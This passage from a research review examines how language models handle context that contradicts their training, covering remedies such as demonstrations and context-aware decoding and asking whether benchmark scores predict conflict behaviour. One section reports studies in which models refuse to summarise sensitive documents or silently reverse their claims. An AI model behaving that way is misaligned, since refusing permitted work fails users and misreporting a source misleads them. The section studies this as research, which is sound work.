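Worked examples can direct a model's attention to the change, as long as they include the conflict. The standard prompt for Resisting Correction already contains two examples of repeated sentences, but neither sentence has a mistake, so they fit "copy this exactly" and "copy this and correct it" equally well. Wei and colleagues added another item from the test as a demonstration, which showed the model what to do with an odd sentence.

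A single demonstration in the prompt is often not enough. When Yan and colleagues included one altered puzzle with its solution, accuracy on other altered puzzles rose by an average of 3.8 points across nine models, and GPT-4o's fell slightly. With five altered puzzles, the average gain was 10.3 points. In PaLM, adding reasoning steps to the demonstration improved results on Memo Trap for all but the smallest model, but on Redefine it helped only the largest, by about 6 points.

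Examples had a larger effect on models that answer questions about images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. In one picture, a peacock has three visible legs, but a model asked to count them answers two. The main test had 650 images that agreed with what models usually learn in training and 510 that contradicted it. The researchers balanced the answers in the examples so that a model couldn't gain just by learning which answer was most common.

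With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on the contradictory images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 15.1 points and lost 1.6. The demonstrations probably taught the models more than how to format an answer, since that alone should have raised scores on both kinds of image about equally. Smaller models gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter version became 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of objects in unusual positions.

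Qwen3-VL-32B got 32.6 points better at counting legs on altered animals but 7.0 points worse on normal ones, a decline that the averages don't show. The 235B version showed the same pattern. The examples may have led the models to count legs instead of relying on what they knew, and their counting isn't always reliable.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers tested counting with pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, so that knowledge of animals couldn't interfere. Demonstrations improved the counts for some numbers and worsened them for others. Demonstrations can apparently bring out a skill that a prior was suppressing, but a few of them don't reliably build a skill the model lacks.

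Wang and colleagues also found that, after seeing examples, the models paid less attention to parts of the image that identified the animal and more to parts that showed its legs. In a separate test without examples, blocking the parts associated with the expected answer raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the counting task from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random parts helped less. This makes it more likely that recognising the animal caused some of the errors.

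### Giving the context more weight

Another approach is to repeat the contradictory passage, which made models follow it more in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Their abstract lists repetition among the strategies that harm tasks requiring a model's own knowledge, but their detailed discussion describes that harm as small and the harm from adding explanations as large. When the model had to report both sides, repetition made errors rarer overall but skewed them towards the repeated answer.

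A developer with access to a model's output probabilities can strengthen the context without changing the prompt. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024) introduced context-aware decoding, which compares what the model would write with and without the document:

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *c*, *q*) × [*p*(*y* | *c*, *q*) ÷ *p*(*y* | *q*)]<sup>*α*</sup>.

Here *y* is a possible next token, *q* is the question and *c* is the document. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The number *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and a value of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

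Suppose a model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1 as the capital of Poland, and a document naming London changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The model still answers Warsaw. With *α* = 1, Warsaw gets 0.6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 0.4 and London gets 0.4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.6. After scaling these to sum to 1, London has a probability of 0.8. The document had already divided the odds of Warsaw over London by 6, and the method divides them by 6 again.

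The method also magnifies misleading hints. A passage about Polish trade with Britain might mention London often enough to raise London's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, even though the passage contains nothing about capitals. With the same setting, the method raises that probability to about 0.62, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Later versions try to limit this by adjusting the calculation when they detect a conflict, or by giving the document less weight when it leaves the model uncertain.

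### Comparing the remedies

Hagström and colleagues compared seven techniques on up to nine models. They used passages that supported or contradicted either the model's knowledge or the accepted answer, as well as irrelevant passages. A model scored a point for following a relevant passage or for keeping its original answer when the passage was irrelevant.

| Technique | How it works | Cost to set up | Cost per answer |
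|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on several kinds of passage | High | Low |
| Prompting | Selects the best of 12 prompts | Low | Medium |
| Multi-agent | Has the model check the passage's relevance and its own answer | None | High |
| PH3 (context) | Removes memory heads | High | Low |
| PH3 (memory) | Removes context heads | High | Low |
| COIECD | Adjusts probabilities when it detects a conflict | Medium | Medium |
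| ACD | Weights the answers with and without the passage by their uncertainty | None | Medium |

Jin and colleagues developed the PH3 method from their work on attention heads. Fine-tuning data included counterfactual passages, which the model learned to follow, and irrelevant ones, which it learned to ignore in favour of its own answer. Training on both teaches the model to tell them apart, whereas training on counterfactual passages alone could teach it to accept any passage.

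No technique was best overall. On both of the more realistic datasets, the average gain across all kinds of passage was close to zero, because losses on some kinds offset improvements on others. Removing memory heads made models follow contradictory passages more often but also made them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, while ACD had the opposite effect. Prompting was fairly stable across kinds of passage and takes little compute.

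Fine-tuning could still be worthwhile for particular uses. On questions with Wikipedia passages, it brought Qwen2.5-7B to about the level of the unmodified 32B model. But tests on artificial sentences, such as "The capital of Poland is London", greatly overstated how well remedies work. Fine-tuning, prompting and removing memory heads all produced perfect scores on CounterFact's false statements, and none had a comparable effect on the realistic datasets.

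Developers using any of these techniques also need to decide when the model should follow a passage and when it should ignore one, because a change that helps it follow passages can stop it from ignoring them, as Sun and colleagues' explanations did. A permanent bias towards context may help a search assistant that summarises trusted documents, but it would make a fact-checker worse.

### Training an assistant

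Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change how a model treats claims it has learned are false or harmful. Among the Qwen models that Hagström and colleagues tested, those trained to follow instructions were less likely to follow CounterFact's false statements. They generally handled contradictory evidence better in real fact-checking, perhaps because that task often required them to say the evidence was insufficient.

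*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 940 pairs of documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair are identical except that one makes a claim that agrees with the position models usually take, and the other makes a claim that contradicts it. The model has to summarise the document, so whether it agrees with the claim is irrelevant. A summary passes if it reports the claim accurately, even if the model adds a separate note of disagreement. The main measure is the pass rate for claims that match models' usual position minus the pass rate for claims that contradict it.

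All 22 models and training checkpoints tested, from eight families, had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and 66.7% of its summaries of opposed claims passed. The gap was close to zero on political and other subjective claims, where models have no firm belief. This supports the idea that the failures depend on a strong prior.

Many of the failures are visible, although the paper's title refers to models that "silently override" their task. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Claude refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without saying so 1.3% of the time. After preference training, the largest Tulu-3 model silently reversed 46.9% of such claims. A reader who gets a refusal can look at the document, but a reversed summary leaves them believing that the study found the opposite. Both failures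 count equally toward the overall gap.

Within the same family, larger models had larger gaps. Llama-3.1's gap grew from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, and asking the larger model to reason first widened it to 40.7. Reasoning had a different effect on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Seven models misreported 37% to 46% of these posts without reasoning and 17% to 42% with it. Only two of the 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim, and most failures softened it. The posts were informal and less forceful than the artificial documents, so the high rate of silent reversal on those documents may not carry over to ordinary text.

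Two model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, had checkpoints that show when the gap appeared. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning (points) | Gap after DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
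| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of this to safety training, and they tested the idea by retraining an 8-billion-parameter model with the safety data removed from both stages. The pass rate on the sensitive documents rose by 7.5 points after DPO. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 points to 20.2, partly because the model became less faithful on factual and mathematical claims. Safety data therefore explains some of the failures on sensitive topics but little of the overall gap.

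The preference data may have a broader effect. The researchers suggest that DPO penalizes accurate summaries of false claims because human or automated raters prefer responses that correct the claims. Their check only partly supports this. The model used to score responses for Tulu-3 rated faithful summaries higher in 97.4% of comparisons on subjective topics and 78.6% on sensitive ones. The training signal was weaker on sensitive documents, but it still favored faithful summaries.

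Telling models to report the source faithfully helped most of the 15 tested, including GPT-4o, whose pass rate rose by 17.5 points, but made five worse. Gemma-3-12B had often passed by reporting a claim and adding a separate disclaimer. The new instruction forbade adding any opinion, and the model's pass rate on one group of sensitive claims fell by 26.3 points. Changing the preference data worked better. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was always preferred, and reran only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

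## Whether broad benchmark scores predict behaviour under conflict

Models that do better on ordinary questions usually do better on conflict questions too, at least when the two sets are matched versions of one test. It is much less clear whether high scorers also lose less accuracy on the conflict questions, because the answer depends on the test and on how one measures the loss. There is little direct evidence from a broad index, since the main comparison covers only six models. Correlations not credited to a paper come from applying the standard formulas to published scores.

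### Two halves of the same test

Wu and colleagues argue that results on ordinary tasks are a good guide to results under changed rules. Part of their evidence comes from GPT-4 alone. When they made sums longer, asked for later notes in a melody or showed fewer cards of a SET, GPT-4's accuracy fell under both the usual and the changed rules. Chord types on which it was less accurate with a normally tuned guitar also tended to be harder with a retuned one. These results suggest that harder problems tend to remain harder when the rules change, but results from a single model can't show whether models that do better on ordinary tasks also do better under changed rules.

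The paper compares models only briefly. On most of the 11 tasks, the models that did best under the usual rules also did best under the changed ones, but the paper covers only four models and gives no correlation coefficient. The compass task was a partial exception. GPT-4 was the most accurate with ordinary directions but lost the most accuracy when they changed. PaLM-2 started lower and lost the least, possibly because its training data followed different conventions.

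Addition was another exception, because the models scored almost the same in base ten, the default. GPT-4 was slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 in base ten but easily the best of the three in base nine, so their base-ten scores did not help predict which would do best in base nine.

RoR-Bench, the Chinese benchmark of altered puzzles, covers far more models. Yan and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of about 0.72 between accuracy on the original text problems and on the variants. (Pearson's correlation is 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend.) They take this as a sign that a model's general ability still matters on the altered problems.

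That is a fair reading, but the advantage was small. A model that scored 10 points higher on the originals scored only about 2.4 points higher on the variants. Much of the correlation also comes from including weak models. Among the ten best results on the original problems, the correlation is −0.22, which is not a clear relationship with so few results. For example, Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S and OpenAI's o1 both scored 86.1% on the originals, but Hunyuan scored 19.4% on the variants and o1 scored 29.9%.

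On the image problems, the correlation is −0.82, so models that did better on the originals generally did worse on the variants. Much of this correlation comes from GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o, the OpenAI models that tended to name the illusion before answering. Without them, the correlation is −0.37, too weak to establish a trend in the remaining 14 results.

Two other tests described earlier show positive correlations. Across the ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on their trivialised puzzles, accuracy on the original puzzles correlates with accuracy on the altered versions at 0.74. In MemoReason, the test built from Wikipedia articles, the rank correlation between accuracy on real and fictitious documents is 0.98. This is the highest correlation but the least informative about conflict, because the fictitious documents are unfamiliar to the models rather than contradictory to what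 they have learned.

All these correlations are between two halves of one test. The halves have the same subjects, question format, length and marking method, so anything that helps with one half tends to help with the other. A model that can keep track of forty names in a document has an advantage whether the names are real or invented. A broad index lacks this built-in similarity to a conflict test, so the correlation between them could be much lower.

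### A broad index and three "what if" tests

*The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. It compares the rankings of six leading models on this test and on two older ones, IfQA and CounterBench, with their ranking on a broad index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

The paper gives the rank correlations but not the index scores. If no two models tied on the index, only one order of the models fits all three correlations, and the table uses that order.

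| Model, in inferred index order | WhatIfBench (score out of 100) | IfQA (%) | CounterBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.62 | 92.57 | 83.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.11 | 91.86 | 79.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.33 | 90.00 | 78.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.12 | 90.43 | 85.71 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.99 | 89.71 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.26 | 93.00 | 76.74 |
| Rank correlation with the index | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

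The formula for the rank correlation of *n* models without ties is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> ÷ [*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On WhatIfBench, only GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Max change places, so Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> is 2 and *ρ* is 1 − 12 ÷ 210, or 0.94. Those two models are 0.27 points apart on WhatIfBench, so the agreement is about as close as it could be without being perfect.

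The correlation of 0.94 is also unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 720 ways to order six models, and only six of them match a given order this closely. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.94 is significant and the other two correlations are not.

However, a correlation that isn't significant doesn't show that two rankings are unrelated. A rough 95% interval around the IfQA figure runs from −0.78 to 0.84, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations. Both results also depend heavily on one model, Qwen3-Max, which comes last on the index and first on IfQA. Without it, the IfQA correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.90, while the CounterBench correlation falls from 0.37 to −0.10. Results this sensitive to one model are not a sound basis for saying that broad scores fail to predict counterfactual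 reasoning.

### Why the three tests might disagree

The tests differ in what they require. Each IfQA question contains a false assumption, and an answer is correct if it matches a short reference answer. An invented example is "What would Brazil's official language be if Spain had colonised it?" Each CounterBench question describes a causal structure and what happened, then asks what would have happened if one element had been different. The answer is either a value or a yes or no. Because the question supplies the causal structure, a model may be able to answer it without overriding anything it has learned.

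In WhatIfBench, by contrast, the model writes a free-form explanation with no single right outcome. GPT-5.4 breaks the explanation into claims and checks whether the text supports each causal link between them. It also marks the answer against a list of question-specific requirements, such as staying with the premise, covering the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two parts.

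To explain how history would have gone without smartphones, a model must know about economics and technology as well as keep to the premise. About half of the questions concern science or engineering. Scores on a broad index also depend on this kind of knowledge, so the correlation of 0.94 might reflect knowledge more than how models handle the contradiction.

The analysis of weak answers, those scoring below 60, supports this suspicion. For every model, the most common fault was a missing or unsupported causal step. Drifting from the premise, which includes falling back on real-world facts, was less common, affecting 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, 30.3% of Claude's and between 35% and 39% of the other four models'. Premise drift is the part of the test closest to context-memory conflict, and models higher on the index tended to do less of it. However, the rank correlation is about 0.75,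 short of the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six models. The percentages also cover only weak answers, so they don't give the overall rate of premise drift.

The marking could be biased towards the top-ranked model, because OpenAI made both that model and the judge. All six models kept their ranks when the researchers repeated the marking with Claude Sonnet 5, but both judges could share a preference for a certain kind of explanation. The original judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human markers, so they reflected most but not all of what people valued.

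IfQA has a simpler problem: all six models scored between 89.7% and 93.0%, which is too close to rank them reliably. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 700, so only 23 questions separate first place from last, and three separate DeepSeek from Gemini. Because the questions are a sample, each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. The differences between models are somewhat more certain because all six answered the same questions, but a new set could easily change the ranking. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and when models get nine answers in ten right, such rejections could be a large part of the remaining errors.

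The correlation depends as much on which models are compared as on which test is used. On WhatIfBench, four smaller models scored between 40.8 and 44.4, well below all six leading ones. Including weak models usually raises the correlation, since they tend to be worse at most things. This happened in RoR-Bench, where a clear relationship across all the models disappeared among the ten best. An index may therefore distinguish a small model from a leading one quite reliably but not help in choosing between two leading ones.

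### Do high scorers lose less?

None of the three "what if" tests has a matched default condition, so they can't show how much the false premise lowered accuracy. Measuring that requires paired tests, whose results look contradictory. The table gives Pearson correlations across the models in each test. The RoR-Bench figures count a model twice if Yan and colleagues ran it both with and without long thinking.

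| Test | Results compared | Default accuracy and altered accuracy | Default accuracy and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoReason | 9 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| RoR-Bench, text | 25 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| RoR-Bench, images | 17 | −0.82 | 0.96 |
| Trivialised puzzles | 10 | 0.74 | −0.37 |

A positive number in the last column means that better models lose more points. Strong models lost far more points than weak ones on RoR-Bench's altered puzzles, but tended to lose fewer on Malek and colleagues'. Yet the two sets of text puzzles are similar, and the correlation between accuracy on the default and altered versions is almost the same in both.

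Most of the contradiction comes from arithmetic. The correlation between the default score and the gap depends on how widely each set of scores is spread:

corr(default, gap) = (*s*<sub>D</sub> − *r s*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ √(*s*<sub>D</sub><sup>2</sup> + *s*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2*r s*<sub>D</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub>).

*s*<sub>D</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> are the standard deviations of the default and altered scores across models, and *r* is the correlation between those scores. On RoR-Bench's text problems, the standard deviation is 11.4 points for the originals and only 3.8 for the variants, because nearly every model did badly on the variants. The difference between the two scores is therefore the original score minus a roughly constant number, so its correlation with the original score must be near 1. For the trivialised puzzles, the standard deviations are 9.3 for the originals and 19.7 for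 the altered versions, and this correlation changes sign.

The difficulty of the test can determine whether stronger models appear more or less robust. If the altered items are so hard that every model fails them, the models that score highest on the default items will have the largest gaps between default and altered accuracy. If every model gets the default items right because they are so easy, the gap depends mostly on accuracy on the altered items, so stronger models will have the smallest gaps.

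Measuring the loss as a proportion removes some of this effect. On RoR-Bench's text problems, DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 22, but these losses were 74% and 63% of their original scores. All the models kept between 22% and 37% of their original score. The share they kept correlates with the original score at −0.35, but this falls to −0.06 without Qwen2.5-7B, by far the weakest model. By this measure, the stronger models were about as robust as the others.

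### Three answers from one leaderboard

Unequal spread affects MemoReason less, since its real and fictitious scores vary by almost the same amount, but the result still depends on the choice of correlation and on one model. Pearson's correlation between accuracy on the real documents and the gap is 0.10, which suggests no relationship, while the rank correlation is 0.45, which suggests larger gaps for better models. Without the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think, Pearson's correlation rises to 0.43. That model has the largest gap, 5.31 points, and the third-lowest accuracy, and with only nine models it can change the apparent trend on its own. None of these correlations is statistically significant.

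The error ratio, which compares a model's error rates on the two kinds of document, correlates much more clearly with accuracy on the real documents. The rank correlation is 0.93, so more accurate models tended to have larger proportional increases in errors.

This finding is also partly a result of how the error ratio is calculated. Suppose unfamiliar names lower two models' accuracy by two percentage points each. A model with Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate of 4.33% goes to 6.33%, an increase of 46%. A model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's error rate of 21.75% goes to 23.75%, an increase of 9%. The better model has a much higher error ratio, even though both lose the same amount of accuracy. Tighidet and colleagues therefore want people to read accuracy, gap, error ratio and shortcut rate together.

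The gap correlations have two further problems, both due to chance. First, each gap combines the errors in two measurements. GPT-OSS-20B has a gap of 3.10 points with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 4.77, and five of the other eight models' gaps fall inside that interval. If the other gaps are about as uncertain, chance could account for roughly half of the variation between the nine models, or less if the same documents happened to be hard for all of them. If chance does account for half, even a perfect relationship between accuracy and the true gap would appear as a correlation of only about 0.7.

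The second problem is that the default score appears on both sides of the comparison, because it is also used to calculate the gap. If a model gains two points from lucky guesses on the default items, its default score and its gap both rise by two points. Luck alone therefore pushes the correlation upwards. Comparing the gap with the altered score instead pushes the correlation downwards, because lucky guesses on the altered items raise that score and shrink the gap. In MemoReason, switching to the altered score changes Pearson's correlation from 0.10 to −0.04. The change is small because the scores are fairly precise, but it is enough to reverse the sign of such a weak correlation.

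A broad index has less in common with the conflict items, but there is a good reason to use one: relating the gap to a score from a separate test would avoid the shared error. The index would have to cover enough models, and researchers would still need to check that floor and ceiling effects were not producing the result.

GPT-5.2's large drop in performance when told to ignore a plausible passage shows that a capable model can be easily misled, but one case can't show that capable models are misled more than others. That would require the same measurement on many models.

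### Picking the model at the top

People who use a leaderboard often care more about whether the top model is a good choice than about the whole ranking. A low correlation can exaggerate the risk of choosing that model. The next table compares how the model with the highest score on the index or on the default items did under altered conditions with the best result any model achieved under those conditions.

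| Test under altered conditions | Basis for the choice | Model chosen | Its score | Best score available | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIfBench | Index | GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0 |
| MemoReason | Real documents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 0 |
| IfQA | Index | GPT-5.5 | 92.6 | 93.0 (Qwen3-Max) | 0.4 |
| CounterBench | Index | GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 85.7 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 2.1 |
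| RoR-Bench, text | Original problems | DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7 | 29.9 (o1) | 7.2 |
| Trivialised puzzles | Original puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 74.2 (o3) | 11.3 |
| RoR-Bench, images | Original problems | GPT-4.5 | 17.9 | 51.6 (Nova-Pro) | 33.7 |

The six models' ranking on the index is almost unrelated to their ranking on IfQA, but the model that leads the index scores within half a point of the best. On all three "what if" tests, choosing a model by the index would have given a score very close to the best available. This is partly because the leading models' scores are close together, and partly because GPT-5.5 did well on all three.

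Choosing a model by its score on the original puzzles worked worse. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score on RoR-Bench's original text problems but only the seventh-best on the variants. On the image problems, GPT-4.5 was first on the originals and second-last on the variants. Nova-Pro's top score on the image variants isn't necessarily impressive, because at least some of the image questions have a yes-or-no answer, and if most do, a model that guessed would score close to 50%.

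Models lose the most on altered copies of well-known material, where a high score on the original may mean the model has memorised it. The default score then measures both ability and familiarity, and familiarity makes the altered version harder. In MemoReason, familiarity with famous topics adds only a few points. The puzzle results come from older models, so they show what can go wrong when choosing a model by its default score, but not which model to choose now.

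### What a common factor can and cannot predict

If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all the others, a single general ability might explain the results. That ability might also affect how models handle context that contradicts what they have learned, in which case an aggregate score could predict their behaviour under conflict.

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have argued about the idea since. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same kind of analysis to language models. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models.

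For 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, one such sum explained 90% of the variation in scores. The benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and advanced science, had nearly equal weight in the sum. In human mental testing, the comparable sum typically explains 40% to 60%. Krakauer also cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66% for 591 language models.

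The 90% partly reflects progress over time. The 19 models range from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models are generally better than older ones across tasks, so benchmarks will correlate strongly even if they require different abilities. Krakauer acknowledges this and mentions overlapping training data as another possible cause.

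Krakauer therefore repeated the analysis within shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He interprets the fall as a sign of specialisation after reasoning models arrived. The last figure is very weak evidence, though. Four models allow at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even in random numbers. Krakauer also says that this result can't be confirmed statistically.

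Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers another explanation for the common factor, arguing from OpenLLM Leaderboard results that it is mostly a stand-in for model size. In his own statistical model, size influences several abilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

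If Kearns is right, an aggregate score predicts conflict behaviour only to the extent that model size does. Larger models do better on some conflict tasks and worse on others, as the inverse scaling results showed, so a high score could predict better performance on one task and worse performance on another.

Even a factor that explained 100% of the variation in Krakauer's five benchmarks might not predict behaviour under conflict, because none of them tests models with context that contradicts what they have learned. Two models could have identical scores on all five, and therefore the same general score, even if one follows a document that contradicts what it has learned in 99% of cases and the other in 60%. Strong correlations between the five benchmarks don't show that a sixth test would correlate with them.

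The three "what if" tests give some reason to doubt that conflict scores would closely track broad benchmark scores. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of eight benchmarks. Among the six leading models, the rank correlation is 0.37 between WhatIfBench and IfQA, 0.20 between WhatIfBench and CounterBench, and −0.26 between IfQA and CounterBench. The comparison puts the "what if" tests at a disadvantage, since Krakauer's models vary far more in ability than these six. But if tests of counterfactual reasoning agree this poorly with each other among leading models, a single index can't closely match all of them.

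A study of a different kind of behaviour gives another reason not to treat accuracy as a substitute for direct measurement. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the outputs of 12 open reasoning models to test whether the models' stated reasoning stayed consistent and affected their answers. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, they found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between accuracy and this kind of faithfulness. The flawed reasoning doesn't necessarily contradict anything the models have learned, so the study doesn't test context-memory conflict. The analysis also adjusts away the differences between models, which are what a leaderboard is meant to measure.

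Adding conflict scores to the same table of models and benchmarks would directly test whether the common factor extends to conflict. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Those models should be similar in size and release date, because otherwise the correlation would mostly reflect that newer and larger models are better at most things.

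## How to read an aggregate score

Even when a broad benchmark includes some conflict items, they barely affect the total. Suppose that 20 of a test's 1,000 questions, or 2%, come with a context that contradicts what models have learned. Two models both get 92% of the other questions right, but one gets 80% of the conflict questions right and the other gets 40%. Their totals are

0.98 × 92 + 0.02 × 80 = 91.8%

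0.98 × 92 + 0.02 × 40 = 91.0%.

The second model makes three times as many mistakes on the conflict questions, but its total score is only 0.8 points lower. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the difference between two such totals has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a reader would reasonably call the result a tie. On the conflict questions alone, the models get 16 and 8 out of 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

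In general, if conflict items carry a share *w* of the weight, the total is

*A* = (1 − *w*)*R* + *wC*,

where *C* is accuracy on the conflict items and *R* is accuracy on the rest. The difference between two models is therefore

Δ*A* = (1 − *w*)Δ*R* + *w*Δ*C*.

With *w* at 0.02, a lead of 0.82 points on the other questions makes up for a deficit of 40 points under conflict. Nor can anyone work backwards from the total. A score of 91.8% is compatible with any conflict score from 0% to 100%, as long as accuracy on the rest is between 91.6% and 93.7%. (For an index of several benchmarks, *w* is each benchmark's weight times its share of conflict items, added up over all the benchmarks.)

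*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a similar argument about difficulty. Two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on the easiest tasks and the other only on the hardest. The paper proposes also measuring how success is spread across levels of difficulty. That wouldn't reliably reveal failures when context contradicts what a model has learned, because an altered puzzle can be easier than the original.

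Averages also hide differences between ordinary subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of open models with similar overall scores. The median difference was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points subject by subject. Some of that increase is probably chance, since each subject has fewer questions than the whole test. But in 29.5% of all model pairs, the model that scored higher in science scored lower in art and sports.

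### When gains and losses cancel

A total score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and GPQA Diamond, and two that need written answers, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each benchmark, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They answered each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it.

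In 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, total accuracy changed by less than one point. The repeated runs also gave an estimate of how likely each model was to get each question right, and these probabilities changed much more. If one question goes from 90% to 50% and another from 50% to 90%, the average change is zero, but each question has moved by 40 points. The researchers call the average size of these movements instability:

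instability = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |Δ<sub>*i*</sub>|,

where Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the change on question *i* and *N* is the number of questions. They also measured the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Both measures describe changes in the probability of a right answer, not the share of answers that flipped. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, after the researchers subtracted the amount of change they would expect from chance.

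| Model | Accuracy without extra text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Loss on worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
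| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's total didn't change because gains on other questions made up for the losses on its worst tenth. Those losses alone would have lowered the total by about two points. Some totals do show the effect. Mistral's fell by 3.6 points, and Gemini's rose by 8.5 on GPQA Diamond.

Removing a few fragile questions from the benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, because different models changed on different questions, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Making GPT-4.1 think step by step helped more, reducing its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

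As the DistilBERT results showed, a model can handle contradiction well and distraction badly. An aggregate score hides these two problems for different reasons. Made-up words don't change the right answer, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Losses on conflict items, where the context contradicts what the model has learned, may not cancel out, but these items are too rare to affect the total much. Detecting instability requires repeated comparisons of the same question, and detecting trouble with conflict requires scoring the conflict items separately.

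### What a high score is evidence for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge it by how well a score supports a particular claim, so the same score can support one claim and not another. For example, they consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a generally valid test of school maths but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning.

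A high score on a broad index is good evidence that a model will do well on new questions of the same kinds. The earlier comparisons suggest that, for conflict tasks, the score is more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for choosing between two leading ones. It can't show that a model follows a document over its memory, because in ordinary test questions the two don't conflict.

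In psychological testing, a test has content validity if it covers every important part of an ability. An index doesn't cover reliable use of context if it has almost no items in which the context contradicts what the model has learned, however many other items it has. A test has discriminant validity if it doesn't also measure something it shouldn't. HotpotQA, for example, measures memory as well as reading, since GPT-4o could answer many of its questions without the documents.

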